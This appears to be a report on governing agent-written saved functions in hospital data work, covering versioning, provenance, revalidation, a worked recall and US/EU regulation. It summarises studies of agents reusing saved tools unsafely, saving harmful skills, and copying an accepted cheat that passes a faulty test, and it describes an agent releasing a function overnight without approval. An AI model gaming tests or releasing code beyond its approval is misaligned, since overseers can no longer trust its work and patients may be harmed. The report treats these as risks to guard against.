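The conditions attached to a rule also tend to get lost. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, describes one agent-written skill that left out the jurisdiction and case status its rules applied to, and another that left out a clinical condition. Merging skills can also remove task-specific details, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives examples.

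In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent reuses its own tool in a more sensitive setting. They define *misevolution* as an agent's self-improvement leading to unintended harm. They gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write and store a tool while doing it. The second carried a security risk.

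A language model judged the agent's work on the second task unsafe in an average of 65.5% of cases across the eight models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The rates ranged from 56% to 76%, and the "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the figure for the worst model. In about half of the unsafe cases, the stored tool had a weakness. In the others, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task required, which testing the tool alone would not have revealed.

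Shao and colleagues also built five more realistic examples by hand. In one, an agent wrote a tool to find personal data in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. The agent later applied this tool to medical data and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Testing the tool on customer records would not have revealed this problem. This single demonstration doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

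### What later models do

Newer models did better in February 2026 but still often reused tools unsafely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 25-case test of the same design on eleven models. The unsafe rate averaged 43%, ranging from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini-3-Pro. With only 25 cases, the true rate for GPT-5.2 could be anywhere from 11% to 43%.

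They also report a rate of 0% before the agents could save tools. But their measure counts a case as unsafe only if the agent reused a stored tool, so the 0% does not show that newly written code would have been safe.

Reminding agents that saved tools might be unsafe had mixed results. The rate fell from 56% to 16% for Gemini-3-Pro, but stayed at 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 40% to 52% for Kimi K2. A hospital should not rely on such a reminder alone.

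*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reported a larger experiment with written skills. It covered 21 combinations of an agent and a method for saving skills, all with the same underlying model. Each agent worked through a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks, then did three ordinary tasks in a new session with only its saved skills carried over. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, and in 15 of these they caused harm in the new session.

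When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so an agent that learns only from trusted staff's requests is probably at much lower risk.

Mao and colleagues added checks to one of the agents, both when it saved a skill and when it retrieved one. The checks cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 53% to 41%. Another version of the checks accepted a repaired skill only if it still worked on harmless tasks. With that version, the agent completed 52% of its ordinary tasks and the rate of harm was 5.3%.

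Security weaknesses in saved code need the same attention as clinical mistakes. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that resetting an ordinary agent clears a security problem, but a flaw in a saved tool persists. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two of the models produced new tools with weaknesses over 20% of the time on average, and an independent audit before reuse sharply reduced that share.

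### Copying what others have accepted

An agent that writes a new function may use existing ones as examples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this, although its experiments involved teams of agents, not libraries of saved functions.

The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. They were told to report such a problem and not to write code aimed at the test. In most experiments, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which were labelled "accepted" if they had passed the tests. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

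Taking back the acceptance only partly solved the problem. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed it, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

If agents treat a library's approved functions in the same way, a function that passed its acceptance test by a shortcut could lead them to take the same shortcut elsewhere. A hospital that withdraws a function should therefore hide it from agents, not just attach a warning. This is a precaution, since Vaid did not test whether removing a cheat stops agents from copying it. The effect may also be weaker between sessions. New agents that received only an earlier agent's notes cheated in 39% of cases when the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and in 32% when it had seen an empty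 record.

### A scope statement that software can check

A scope statement does little good if only people read it, because agents make most of the calls. *GDPevo* recommends recording three things for each rule: the evidence that triggers it, the outputs it changes and the conditions under which it stops applying. For the kidney function, the statement might look like this:

```
function     stage_kidney_injury, version 2.1
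population   adults admitted to hospital; not obstetric patients
             or patients on long-term dialysis
data         laboratory table, creatinine codes listed in
             find_creatinine 1.3
units        mg/dL or µmol/L, read from the unit column
output       highest stage during the admission, or "unknown"
purpose      monthly rate; research on past patients
not for      decisions about a patient still in hospital
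expires      when the definition, codes or units change
```

The library's software can check much of this statement before each call by looking up each patient's age and dialysis status and comparing the codes and units in the data with those in the statement. For a patient outside the tested population, it should return "out of scope" instead of a stage. Returning 0 would repeat the first draft's mistake with missing baselines.

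Purpose is harder to check. The software can require the agent to name a purpose from the list, but the agent might name the wrong one. Someone should therefore compare the stated purpose with the user's original request in a sample of calls each month.

### Fixed versions and a record of every use

Nobody should change a version of a function after it has been approved. An edited function is a new version with its own number, tests and approval, and every analysis should record which version it used.

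*SKILL-KD* (2026) shows what can happen without this rule. A system repeatedly revised a skill for extracting numbers from documents. At first the skill required the agent to keep units, as in "10 mg". A later edit required it to drop units already in the question, and another changed the rule again for currency. Each edit suited the latest cases. If an agent kept changing a hospital's baseline rule like this, the monthly injury rate would go up and down even if the patients stayed the same.

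Each version also has to specify which versions of other functions and software it uses. Otherwise, a new version of `find_creatinine` could change patients' stages without any edit to the staging function. When the hospital adopts a new version for its monthly report, it should run the old and new versions on the same past months, so that readers can see how much of any change in the results comes from the code.

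Agents should normally see only the current version of each saved function. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on collections of tools that change over time, an agent using GPT-5.5 found 90% of the tools it needed, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. Models also had trouble telling current tools from unavailable or overlapping ones.

The provenance record needs an entry for each version and another for each use:

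| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| **Each version** | The original request; the agent and model that wrote the code; the definition and other sources behind each part of it; test results; who approved it and for what; the functions and software it depends on |
| **Each use** | The time; the version; the person or function that called it; the stated purpose; a copy of the input data or a way to recover it; the output; the report or analysis that used the output |

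Linking each part of the code to its source makes maintenance easier. The system in *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) records the source files behind each claim in a skill, so maintainers can trace what a change affects. If KDIGO changes a threshold, a hospital that keeps such a record can list every function that contains that threshold.

### When to test a function again

Saved material often goes out of date without any error message. *Repo2Skill-Evo* selected 105 new releases of 57 software projects and examined skills written for the previous release. Every new release had made some of the instructions wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines. The study then gave six leading agents the exact changes and asked them to update the skills. The agents scored between 29.9 and 69.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and unnecessary edits. An agent can draft an update to a function,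 but the hospital should test it like any other new version.

A hospital can decide in advance which changes require revalidation. (Regulators have their own rules on changes to software used in patient care.)

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New laboratory code or unit | Count results by code before and after the change; test on patients admitted since |
| New clinical guideline | Have clinicians revise the definition and relabel the test patients |
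| New database or software version | Rerun the function on stored patients and check that every result is identical |
| New model in the agent that calls the function | Check that the agent still chooses the right function and reads its output correctly |
| New version of a function it calls | Test the whole chain |
| New population or purpose | Run a new acceptance test and get the approval required for that use |

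The kidney function will probably face the second of these changes, because KDIGO is revising its definition. The 2012 guideline was still current in August 2026, according to iatroX (2026), a clinical reference site. Once the new guideline is final, the hospital can't reuse the old acceptance test unchanged, because the specialists' reference answers follow the 2012 rule. It should also keep the old version of the function for studies that began under the old definition.

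Software can do some of the monitoring. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, which lists the assumptions a skill depends on and checks only those. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment. With the best model, SkillGuard detected 76% of the changes that affected a skill. It raised no false alarms in 599 harmless cases, whereas a method that monitored every value raised false alarms in 40%.

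Identifying the broken assumption also made skills easier to repair. Models succeeded on the first attempt in 78% of cases when told which assumption had failed, and in 10% when told only that the skill was out of date. However, Fan and colleagues often counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which does not prove that the skill works.

### Monitoring and retirement

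Automatic checks miss some changes, so the hospital also has to monitor the function's results. It can simply run the function every night on 50 past patients whose stages are known. A different result means the function's code or software has changed. This test can't reveal a change in how the laboratory records new patients, so the hospital should also track the number of creatinine results under each laboratory code, the share of patients whose stage is "unknown", and the injury rate.

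The rate varies by chance. If it is usually 30% and the hospital has 1,000 admissions a month, nearly all months will fall between 25.7% and 34.3% when nothing has changed. A stable rate can still hide mistakes, so two specialists could also each stage the same 20 new patients every month, which would take about three hours in total at five minutes per record.

Functions that nobody needs make the others harder to find. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose the right skill 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills. Accuracy fell to 92% with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Better search methods can delay the decline, but a library of 63 functions, like CodeClinic's, may already be large enough to cause some wrong choices.

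*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* reports that libraries kept growing throughout a run unless the system deleted or merged skills. Deleting clinical functions seems safer than merging them, because merging can remove the conditions on their use.

Retirement can happen in stages. One version of Mao and colleagues' system first ranks a suspect skill lower in searches, then quarantines it, with the possibility of return, and finally retires it. When they removed retirement from the basic version, the agent retrieved unsafe skills in 17.3% of new-session tasks instead of 8.7%. The hospital should hide a retired function from agents but keep its code, since someone may need to reproduce or correct an old result.

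### Recalling a faulty version

Suppose that on March 1 the emergency department starts using a new blood analyser. The laboratory stores the analyser's results under a new code, "CREA POC", which is not on the list in `find_creatinine` 1.3. The scope check doesn't stop the calls, because it only looks for unlisted codes with "creatinine" in their names.

The function now misses the arrival values of many emergency patients. Some were at their worst on arrival and improved with treatment, so the staging function gives them too low a stage or reports no injury.

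The monthly injury rate was 30.0% in February. It falls to 26.8% in March and 26.5% in April. Each figure is within the normal range for a single month. But with 2,000 admissions over two months, the normal range starts at 26.9%, and the combined rate is just under 26.7%. This sets off an alarm in early May, and the hospital begins a recall:

1. **Block the version.** The library's owner disables `find_creatinine` 1.3 the same day, before anyone knows the cause. Every call to it now stops with an error, including calls from other functions.
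2. **Find the cause and the dates.** A clinician looks at the charts of 20 emergency patients and notices that several have no arrival value, although the patient's record shows one. The laboratory confirms that it introduced the new code on March 1. Results based only on earlier data are unaffected, even though they used the same version.
3. **Trace the results.** The provenance record lists 212 results since January that used version 1.3, directly or through another function. Of these, 61 included data from March 1 or later.
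4. **Correct and test the function.** The agent writes version 1.4, which includes the new code. The existing test patients were all admitted before March, so two specialists stage 100 emergency patients admitted since then, which takes them about 17 hours in total. Version 1.4 has to pass on both groups, and a reviewer reads the change.
5. **Rerun the affected analyses.** The hospital first runs version 1.3 again on the saved data, in a separate copy of the system. If this doesn't reproduce an original result, something else has changed too. It then runs version 1.4 on the same data and compares the two.

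| | Used version 1.3 | Included data from March 1 or later | Changed with version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Research analyses | 38 | 9 | 5 |
| Exploratory questions | 170 | 50 | 16 |
| Total | 212 | 61 | 23 |

The corrected rates are 30.1% for March and 29.9% for April, so there was no real fall. One of the research analyses had concluded that a new intravenous fluid policy, introduced in March, was preventing kidney injuries, but the apparent benefit disappears with version 1.4.

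Without the provenance record, the hospital would not know which results to check. If the agent had written a separate script for each of the 61 analyses, only some might have included the new code, and someone would have had to read every script to find out which.

The hospital sends the owners of the 23 changed results the old and new figures and explains why they differ. It tells the owners of the other 38 that their results still stand. It adds a count of arrival values to its monthly checks, which would have shown the problem within days, and asks the laboratory to announce new codes in advance.

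The record can't show every place the error has spread. An agent may have copied part of `find_creatinine` into its own script, so the hospital searches its stored code for the old list of laboratory codes. Someone may also have pasted the April rate into a slide or an email, so the hospital sends everyone who uses the library a notice with the version number, the affected dates and the corrected rates.

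## Rules for saved functions in patient care and regulated research

A hospital can set its own levels of approval for saved functions, but the law adds requirements. These depend mainly on what the function is for, and much less on whether a person or an agent wrote it. The kidney-staging function could serve four purposes:

| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research on past patients | Ethics approval and privacy law | Ethics approval and data protection law |
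| Analysis of a drug trial for a regulator | International trial guidelines and federal rules on electronic records | The same trial guidelines and EU guidance on computerised systems |
| Hospital dashboard | No device rules for a monthly rate; possibly a device if it stages current patients | No device rules for a monthly rate; a device if it stages current patients |
| Alert that prompts treatment | Almost certainly a device | A device, and possibly "high-risk" AI from August 2028 |

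### Research on past patients

Suppose a researcher uses the function to find out whether patients on a new antibiotic had more kidney injuries. American and EU law define a medical device by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A study of past patients has no such purpose, so device rules don't apply. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research. The researcher still needs permission to use the records, and to send patient data to an outside company's model if the agent does that.

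None of these rules requires the researcher to validate the function. However, a company might later cite the study in an application to a regulator, and would then have to show how the function was written and tested. A provenance record covers most of this. Ahn recommends also documenting which tools and data the agent accessed and which intermediate outputs the team kept. Keeping these records takes little effort during the study and may be impossible afterwards.

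### A trial analysis for a regulator

Suppose a company tests a drug meant to prevent kidney injury after heart surgery and uses a saved function to determine which of the 2,000 participants had that injury. Regulators in the United States and Europe follow guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its trial statistics guideline, E9, calls for reliable analysis software with documented testing. Its good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), adds quality control of statistical programs and requires that others can trace each result back to the raw data. E6(R3) has applied in the EU since July 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it that September.

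A US regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires systems to be *validated*, meaning there is evidence that they work accurately and consistently. For the kidney function, this means written requirements, tests with expected results, and new tests after each change. The acceptance test provides part of this evidence. The team also has to validate the software around the function, for example by checking that the library runs version 2.1 when the analysis calls for it.

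Part 11 also requires an *audit trail*, a secure, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each record. If someone corrects a creatinine value from 1.4 to 1.1 mg/dL, the trail must show both values. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on computerised systems in trials, in effect since 2023, has similar requirements. An agent should have its own account. If it works under a statistician's login, the trail will record the wrong author. Part 11 also requires the people who develop or maintain the system to have suitable education, training and experience. An agent can't meet this condition, so a qualified person has to take responsibility for its code.

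The function must be final before anyone learns which participants received the drug. Otherwise, an agent could see the groups and then try every combination of three baseline rules and two comparison signs. If the drug does nothing and six independent analyses each have a 5% chance of showing a false benefit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The agent's analyses would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. The team can avoid this by having the agent develop the function on data from other patients.

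In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about drugs. It sets out seven steps: define the question, define the AI's role, assess the risk, plan the tests, carry them out, document the results, and decide whether the AI is adequate for that role. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the AI and how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high if a saved function determines a trial's main outcome.

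But the draft may not cover the function, because it concerns AI models and the finished function is ordinary code. If the agent chooses a baseline rule during the analysis, the draft fits well. If the agent only wrote code that people have since tested and frozen, the usual rules on trial software seem to fit better. A trial team should ask FDA early which rules apply, and check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

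FDA's guidance on *computer software assurance*, final since September 2025, covers software that device manufacturers use in production or in their quality systems. It doesn't cover trial analyses or the software inside a device. The guidance would apply if a maker of dialysis machines used a saved function to find kidney injuries among customer complaints. The company would identify the function's intended use, judge whether a failure could make its products unsafe, choose tests to match that risk, and keep a record. A hospital could use the same approach for its low-risk functions.

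### A hospital dashboard

A dashboard that shows managers the monthly injury rate isn't used to diagnose or treat any patient, so it generally falls outside device rules. That changes if a doctor can click on the rate and see which of today's patients are in stage 2.

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some software of this kind from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance dated January 29, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

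1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device.
2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The kidney function may not meet the first condition. FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information and repeated measurements as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between them. The function seems to fall between two of FDA's examples. In the first, software reads a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a blood test that includes creatinine, and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. FDA does not consider this a device, but it does consider software a device if it analyses troponin readings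 over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack. The kidney function uses the same kind of data as the first example, but like the second, it calculates a specific diagnostic result from changes over time.

To meet the fourth condition, the dashboard would have to show more than "stage 2", such as the rise in creatinine from 0.7 mg/dL two months ago to 1.4 now, the definition the function applied, and how well the function performed in testing. FDA also recommends showing missing or unexpected data, such as a missing baseline. This is easier with a saved function than with newly written code, because the hospital can write the explanation once.

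American rules do not require licensed practitioners to register as manufacturers if they make devices solely for their own practice. It is unclear how far this exemption covers a hospital whose agent writes the software.

The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. It does not exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so a *notified body*, an outside organisation that governments designate, normally has to assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

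Article 5(5) lets a hospital avoid the outside assessment if it makes the device and uses it only within the same institution. The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital also needs a quality management system, documentation of the design and performance, a public declaration, and a process for reviewing experience and correcting faults. It must justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance, so saving money is probably not a sufficient reason if a company sells a suitable product. The hospital can't transfer the device to another legal entity under the exemption, so it couldn't share the function with a separately owned hospital.

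### An alert that prompts treatment

Suppose the function runs every hour and sends a doctor a message to stop a drug that is damaging a patient's kidneys. FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. FDA doesn't mention kidney injury, but the same reasoning applies because the alert gives a specific instruction and the doctor may have little time to check it. FDA notes that automation bias increases when a situation is urgent.

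The guidance sets no number of hours at which a decision becomes time-critical, but one example suggests a rough boundary. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains a focus of FDA's oversight, while similar software that predicts long-term risk may not be. A hospital should therefore plan to treat an hourly alert as a device. The maker may need FDA's authorisation before marketing it, depending on the device's risk class.

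In the EU, the alert would probably be a class IIb or III medical device. The AI Act may also apply. It classifies a medical device as high-risk if the device requires an outside assessment and either is an AI system or relies on one for its safety. The maker then has duties on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. A hospital that uses the system has to follow its instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and monitor how it works.

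The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for separately listed uses. Hospitals must already support AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems.

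The date could matter less if the law changes again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of products. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that part, and its requirements apply through each sector's own law instead.

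Whether the kidney function is an AI system is also debatable. The AI Act's introduction excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The function applies a few fixed rules and learns nothing, but an agent chose some of those rules. If a clinician approves every line, people have arguably defined the rules, but the Act doesn't settle this. A function made under the hospital exemption needs no outside assessment, so it seems to fall outside the high-risk category even if it is an AI system.

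The United Kingdom has its own device regulations. British and American officials were still developing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, an October 2026 report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

### What the software standard requires of code

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, requires the maker to plan the work, write down requirements, link them to tests, control versions, manage risks, record problems, and repeat the relevant tests after a change. It does not set a minimum accuracy for the software.

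The amount of work depends on the worst harm a failure could cause. Software is class A if a failure can't cause injury, class B if it could cause non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. A patient with severe kidney failure could die if the alert missed them, so the alert would be class C unless something outside the software, such as a daily check by a kidney specialist, reduces the risk enough. For class C, the maker also has to document the detailed design of each unit of code.

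The standard has a category called *software of unknown provenance*, which includes existing code without adequate records of its development. A function that an agent saved months ago without requirements or test results would probably belong there, and the maker would need to assess the risk of building it into a device. A complete provenance record keeps a function out of this category.

An agent can help with some of this work. In AutoMedImg, the medical imaging system from Zhao and colleagues, one of the checking agents uses a summary of IEC 62304's conventions. When a program passes the checks and performs well enough, the system automatically stores it for reuse. But besides following the conventions, complying with the standard requires someone to decide which risks are acceptable in the hospital where the program will run, and nobody can determine that from the code.

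### Who is the maker?

Under EU law, a manufacturer is a natural or legal person, so an agent can't be one. If a hospital's clinicians direct an agent to write a function and the hospital uses it on patients, the hospital is the maker, even if none of its staff wrote any code.

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians described what they wanted in ordinary language, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built medical imaging models for 12 tasks. For a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, the agent also wrote instructions for clinical use. It warned against using the model on children and on patients who already had a chest drain. In patients with a drain, the model found only 55% of cases. A hospital could use such instructions as a first draft of a scope statement.

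A clinician would have to read the instructions carefully. According to them, the default setting is meant to limit false alarms, so the model misses about four in ten collapsed lungs. The stated reason is that a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to choose the opposite setting. All six clinicians who tried the system said such models need extensive external testing before clinical use.

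### When an agent adds a function overnight

Suppose the alert is in use as an authorised device. At 2 a.m., the agent that maintains the library receives a question about patients who are producing little urine. It writes a function called `stage_by_urine_output`, runs its own tests and saves the function. At 7 a.m., the alert starts using it.

| What the rules assume | What happened overnight |
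|---|---|
| A named maker | Still the hospital, but nobody there knows the function exists |
| A stated purpose | The agent inferred one from a single question |
| Tests against written requirements | The agent wrote both the requirements and the tests |
| A fixed version | The library can assign a number and prevent edits |
| An audit trail | The software can record every step |
| A planned and approved change | Nobody planned or approved it |

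Software can track a saved function's version and keep its audit trail without anyone present. Stating the function's purpose is the first step to fail when no one is there. Without a stated purpose, the hospital can't determine which rules apply, which patients to test the function on, or which errors would be dangerous.

Labelling 400 patients for an acceptance test takes two specialists about 67 hours in total, and the hospital would need new reference answers for each new kind of function. Even if the hospital could test one function every night, and each was only 85% accurate, the chance that at least one reached the pass mark of 360 within a year would be 1 − 0.998³⁶⁵, or about 52%. A pass mark that is strict enough for 20 attempts is therefore too lenient when an agent keeps submitting functions.

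The simplest solution is to separate saving a function from releasing it. The agent can write and store a function overnight, but the library blocks every call to it until a person has defined its purpose, tested it and approved it. Until then, the function is only a proposal, and the existing rules can apply to it as they do to code from a junior programmer.

### What a change plan could cover

In the United States, makers of medical devices can agree on certain software changes with FDA in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, so they don't need a new authorisation for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA issued the current version in August 2025 with the same three parts.

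The 2024 text recommends that the plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. All changes must keep the device within its intended use. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, so an agent could not extend its own permissions.

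For the kidney alert, a plan could cover some changes better than others:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Add the laboratory code for a new blood analyser | Probably, because it is a new source of the same measurement |
| Have the agent rewrite `find_creatinine` with the same inputs and outputs | Possibly, if the plan fixes the limits and tests |
| Add urine output to the staging rule | Uncertain, because FDA allows only limited new kinds of input |
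| Adopt KDIGO's next definition | Not before the definition is final |
| Use the alert for children | Probably not, if FDA authorised it only for adults |
| Add an alert for sepsis | No, because this is a new intended use |

The first row would have covered the new laboratory code that led to the recall described earlier. A plan could have set out how to add the code, which patients to test and whom to notify.

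The second row depends on how specific a plan has to be. FDA will consider plans for software that changes automatically, such as a model that retrains itself on new data. The maker can't know exactly what the retrained model will contain, but can limit what changes and set how well the model must perform. By the same reasoning, a plan might allow an agent to write any version of `find_creatinine` that returns the same kind of output and passes specified tests. The guidance's example devices don't include an agent that writes code, so FDA could decide otherwise.

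At most, a plan could plausibly cover a new helper function inside the device, such as one that removes duplicate results, if the alert's purpose, patients and outputs stay the same. A plan for "any new function the agent finds useful" would not work, because it wouldn't specify the change or how to test it.

This guidance covers device software that contains an AI model, and the kidney function contains none. The law also allows change plans for other devices, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a general guidance on these plans among those the agency intended to finalise.

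*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in August. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for a change that its maker determined in advance and documented for the first assessment.

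### Are the existing rules enough?

The case for the existing rules is that they already depend on purpose and risk. A wrong stage does the same harm whoever wrote the code, so a separate law for agent-written functions would add work without necessarily making patients safer. Some think even the existing rules go too far. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote FDA's commissioner as saying the January 2026 revisions were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

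Evidence also supports systems in which a language model calls a fixed tool, which existing rules handle well. In an evaluation of clinical calculations cited by Ahn, task-specific calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for one group of agents and from 64% to 4.8% for another. A regulator can assess such a calculator as it would any other software.

The case for new rules is strongest for agents that release their own functions. Regulators ordinarily authorise a device based on evidence about that product. But when an agent keeps adding functions, testing the current ones doesn't show how often it will produce a faulty one. A regulator would need evidence about the process, such as how many faulty functions pass its checks and how quickly someone finds them.

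FDA is considering whether generative AI needs a different approach. In August, it published a discussion paper on risk assessment, evaluation before marketing and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice (RAPS, *GenAI*), including comments from patients, care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

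In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. By these criteria, a staging function that only informs a doctor would need less evidence than the same function connected to a system that orders treatment. The Chamber also warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and wants FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

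Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The researcher Ahn argues that clinicians and investigators should remain accountable, and that current evidence doesn't justify autonomous clinical action. He wants trials in real clinical settings before agents influence care.

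The existing rules seem sufficient for a fixed function that a person has approved, though it can be hard to tell which of them apply. They offer no workable route for an agent to put new functions into clinical use by itself. FDA may clarify some of this soon, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

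### The file for one function

A hospital or trial team should keep one file for each version of a function. For exploratory research, the first four documents are good practice rather than a legal requirement.

| Document | Contents for the kidney function | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Adults in hospital; who uses the stage and for what; excluded patients and uses | All four uses |
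| Requirements | The clinicians' definition, with each sentence linked to code and a test | All four uses |
| Provenance record | The agent and model, the original request, the sources, the session log and the software versions | All four uses |
| Test report | Held-out results by subgroup and severity, the origin of the reference answers, and known weaknesses | All four uses |
| Release approval | Names and qualifications of the reviewers, what they checked, the date and the version | Trial, dashboard, alert |
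| Regulatory assessment | Why the function is or isn't a device, its class, and the date of each law or guidance consulted | Trial, dashboard, alert |
| Trial records | The analysis plan, proof that the function was final before unblinding, system validation and audit trails | Trial |
| Risk analysis | What happens if the stage is wrong, missing or late, and what would prevent harm | Dashboard that stages patients, alert |
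| Information for users | The inputs, baseline, definition, test results and missing data, in plain language | Dashboard that stages patients, alert |
| Authorisation or exemption | FDA's decision or the notified body's certificate; for an EU hospital's own device, the Article 5(5) justification and public declaration | Any use as a device |
| Change and incident records | Planned changes and their tests, complaints, errors, corrections and recalls | Trial, dashboard, alert |

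The regulatory assessment needs a named owner and a review date. An assessment from 2025 would cite FDA decision-support guidance that the agency has since replaced, and would give the wrong start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties.
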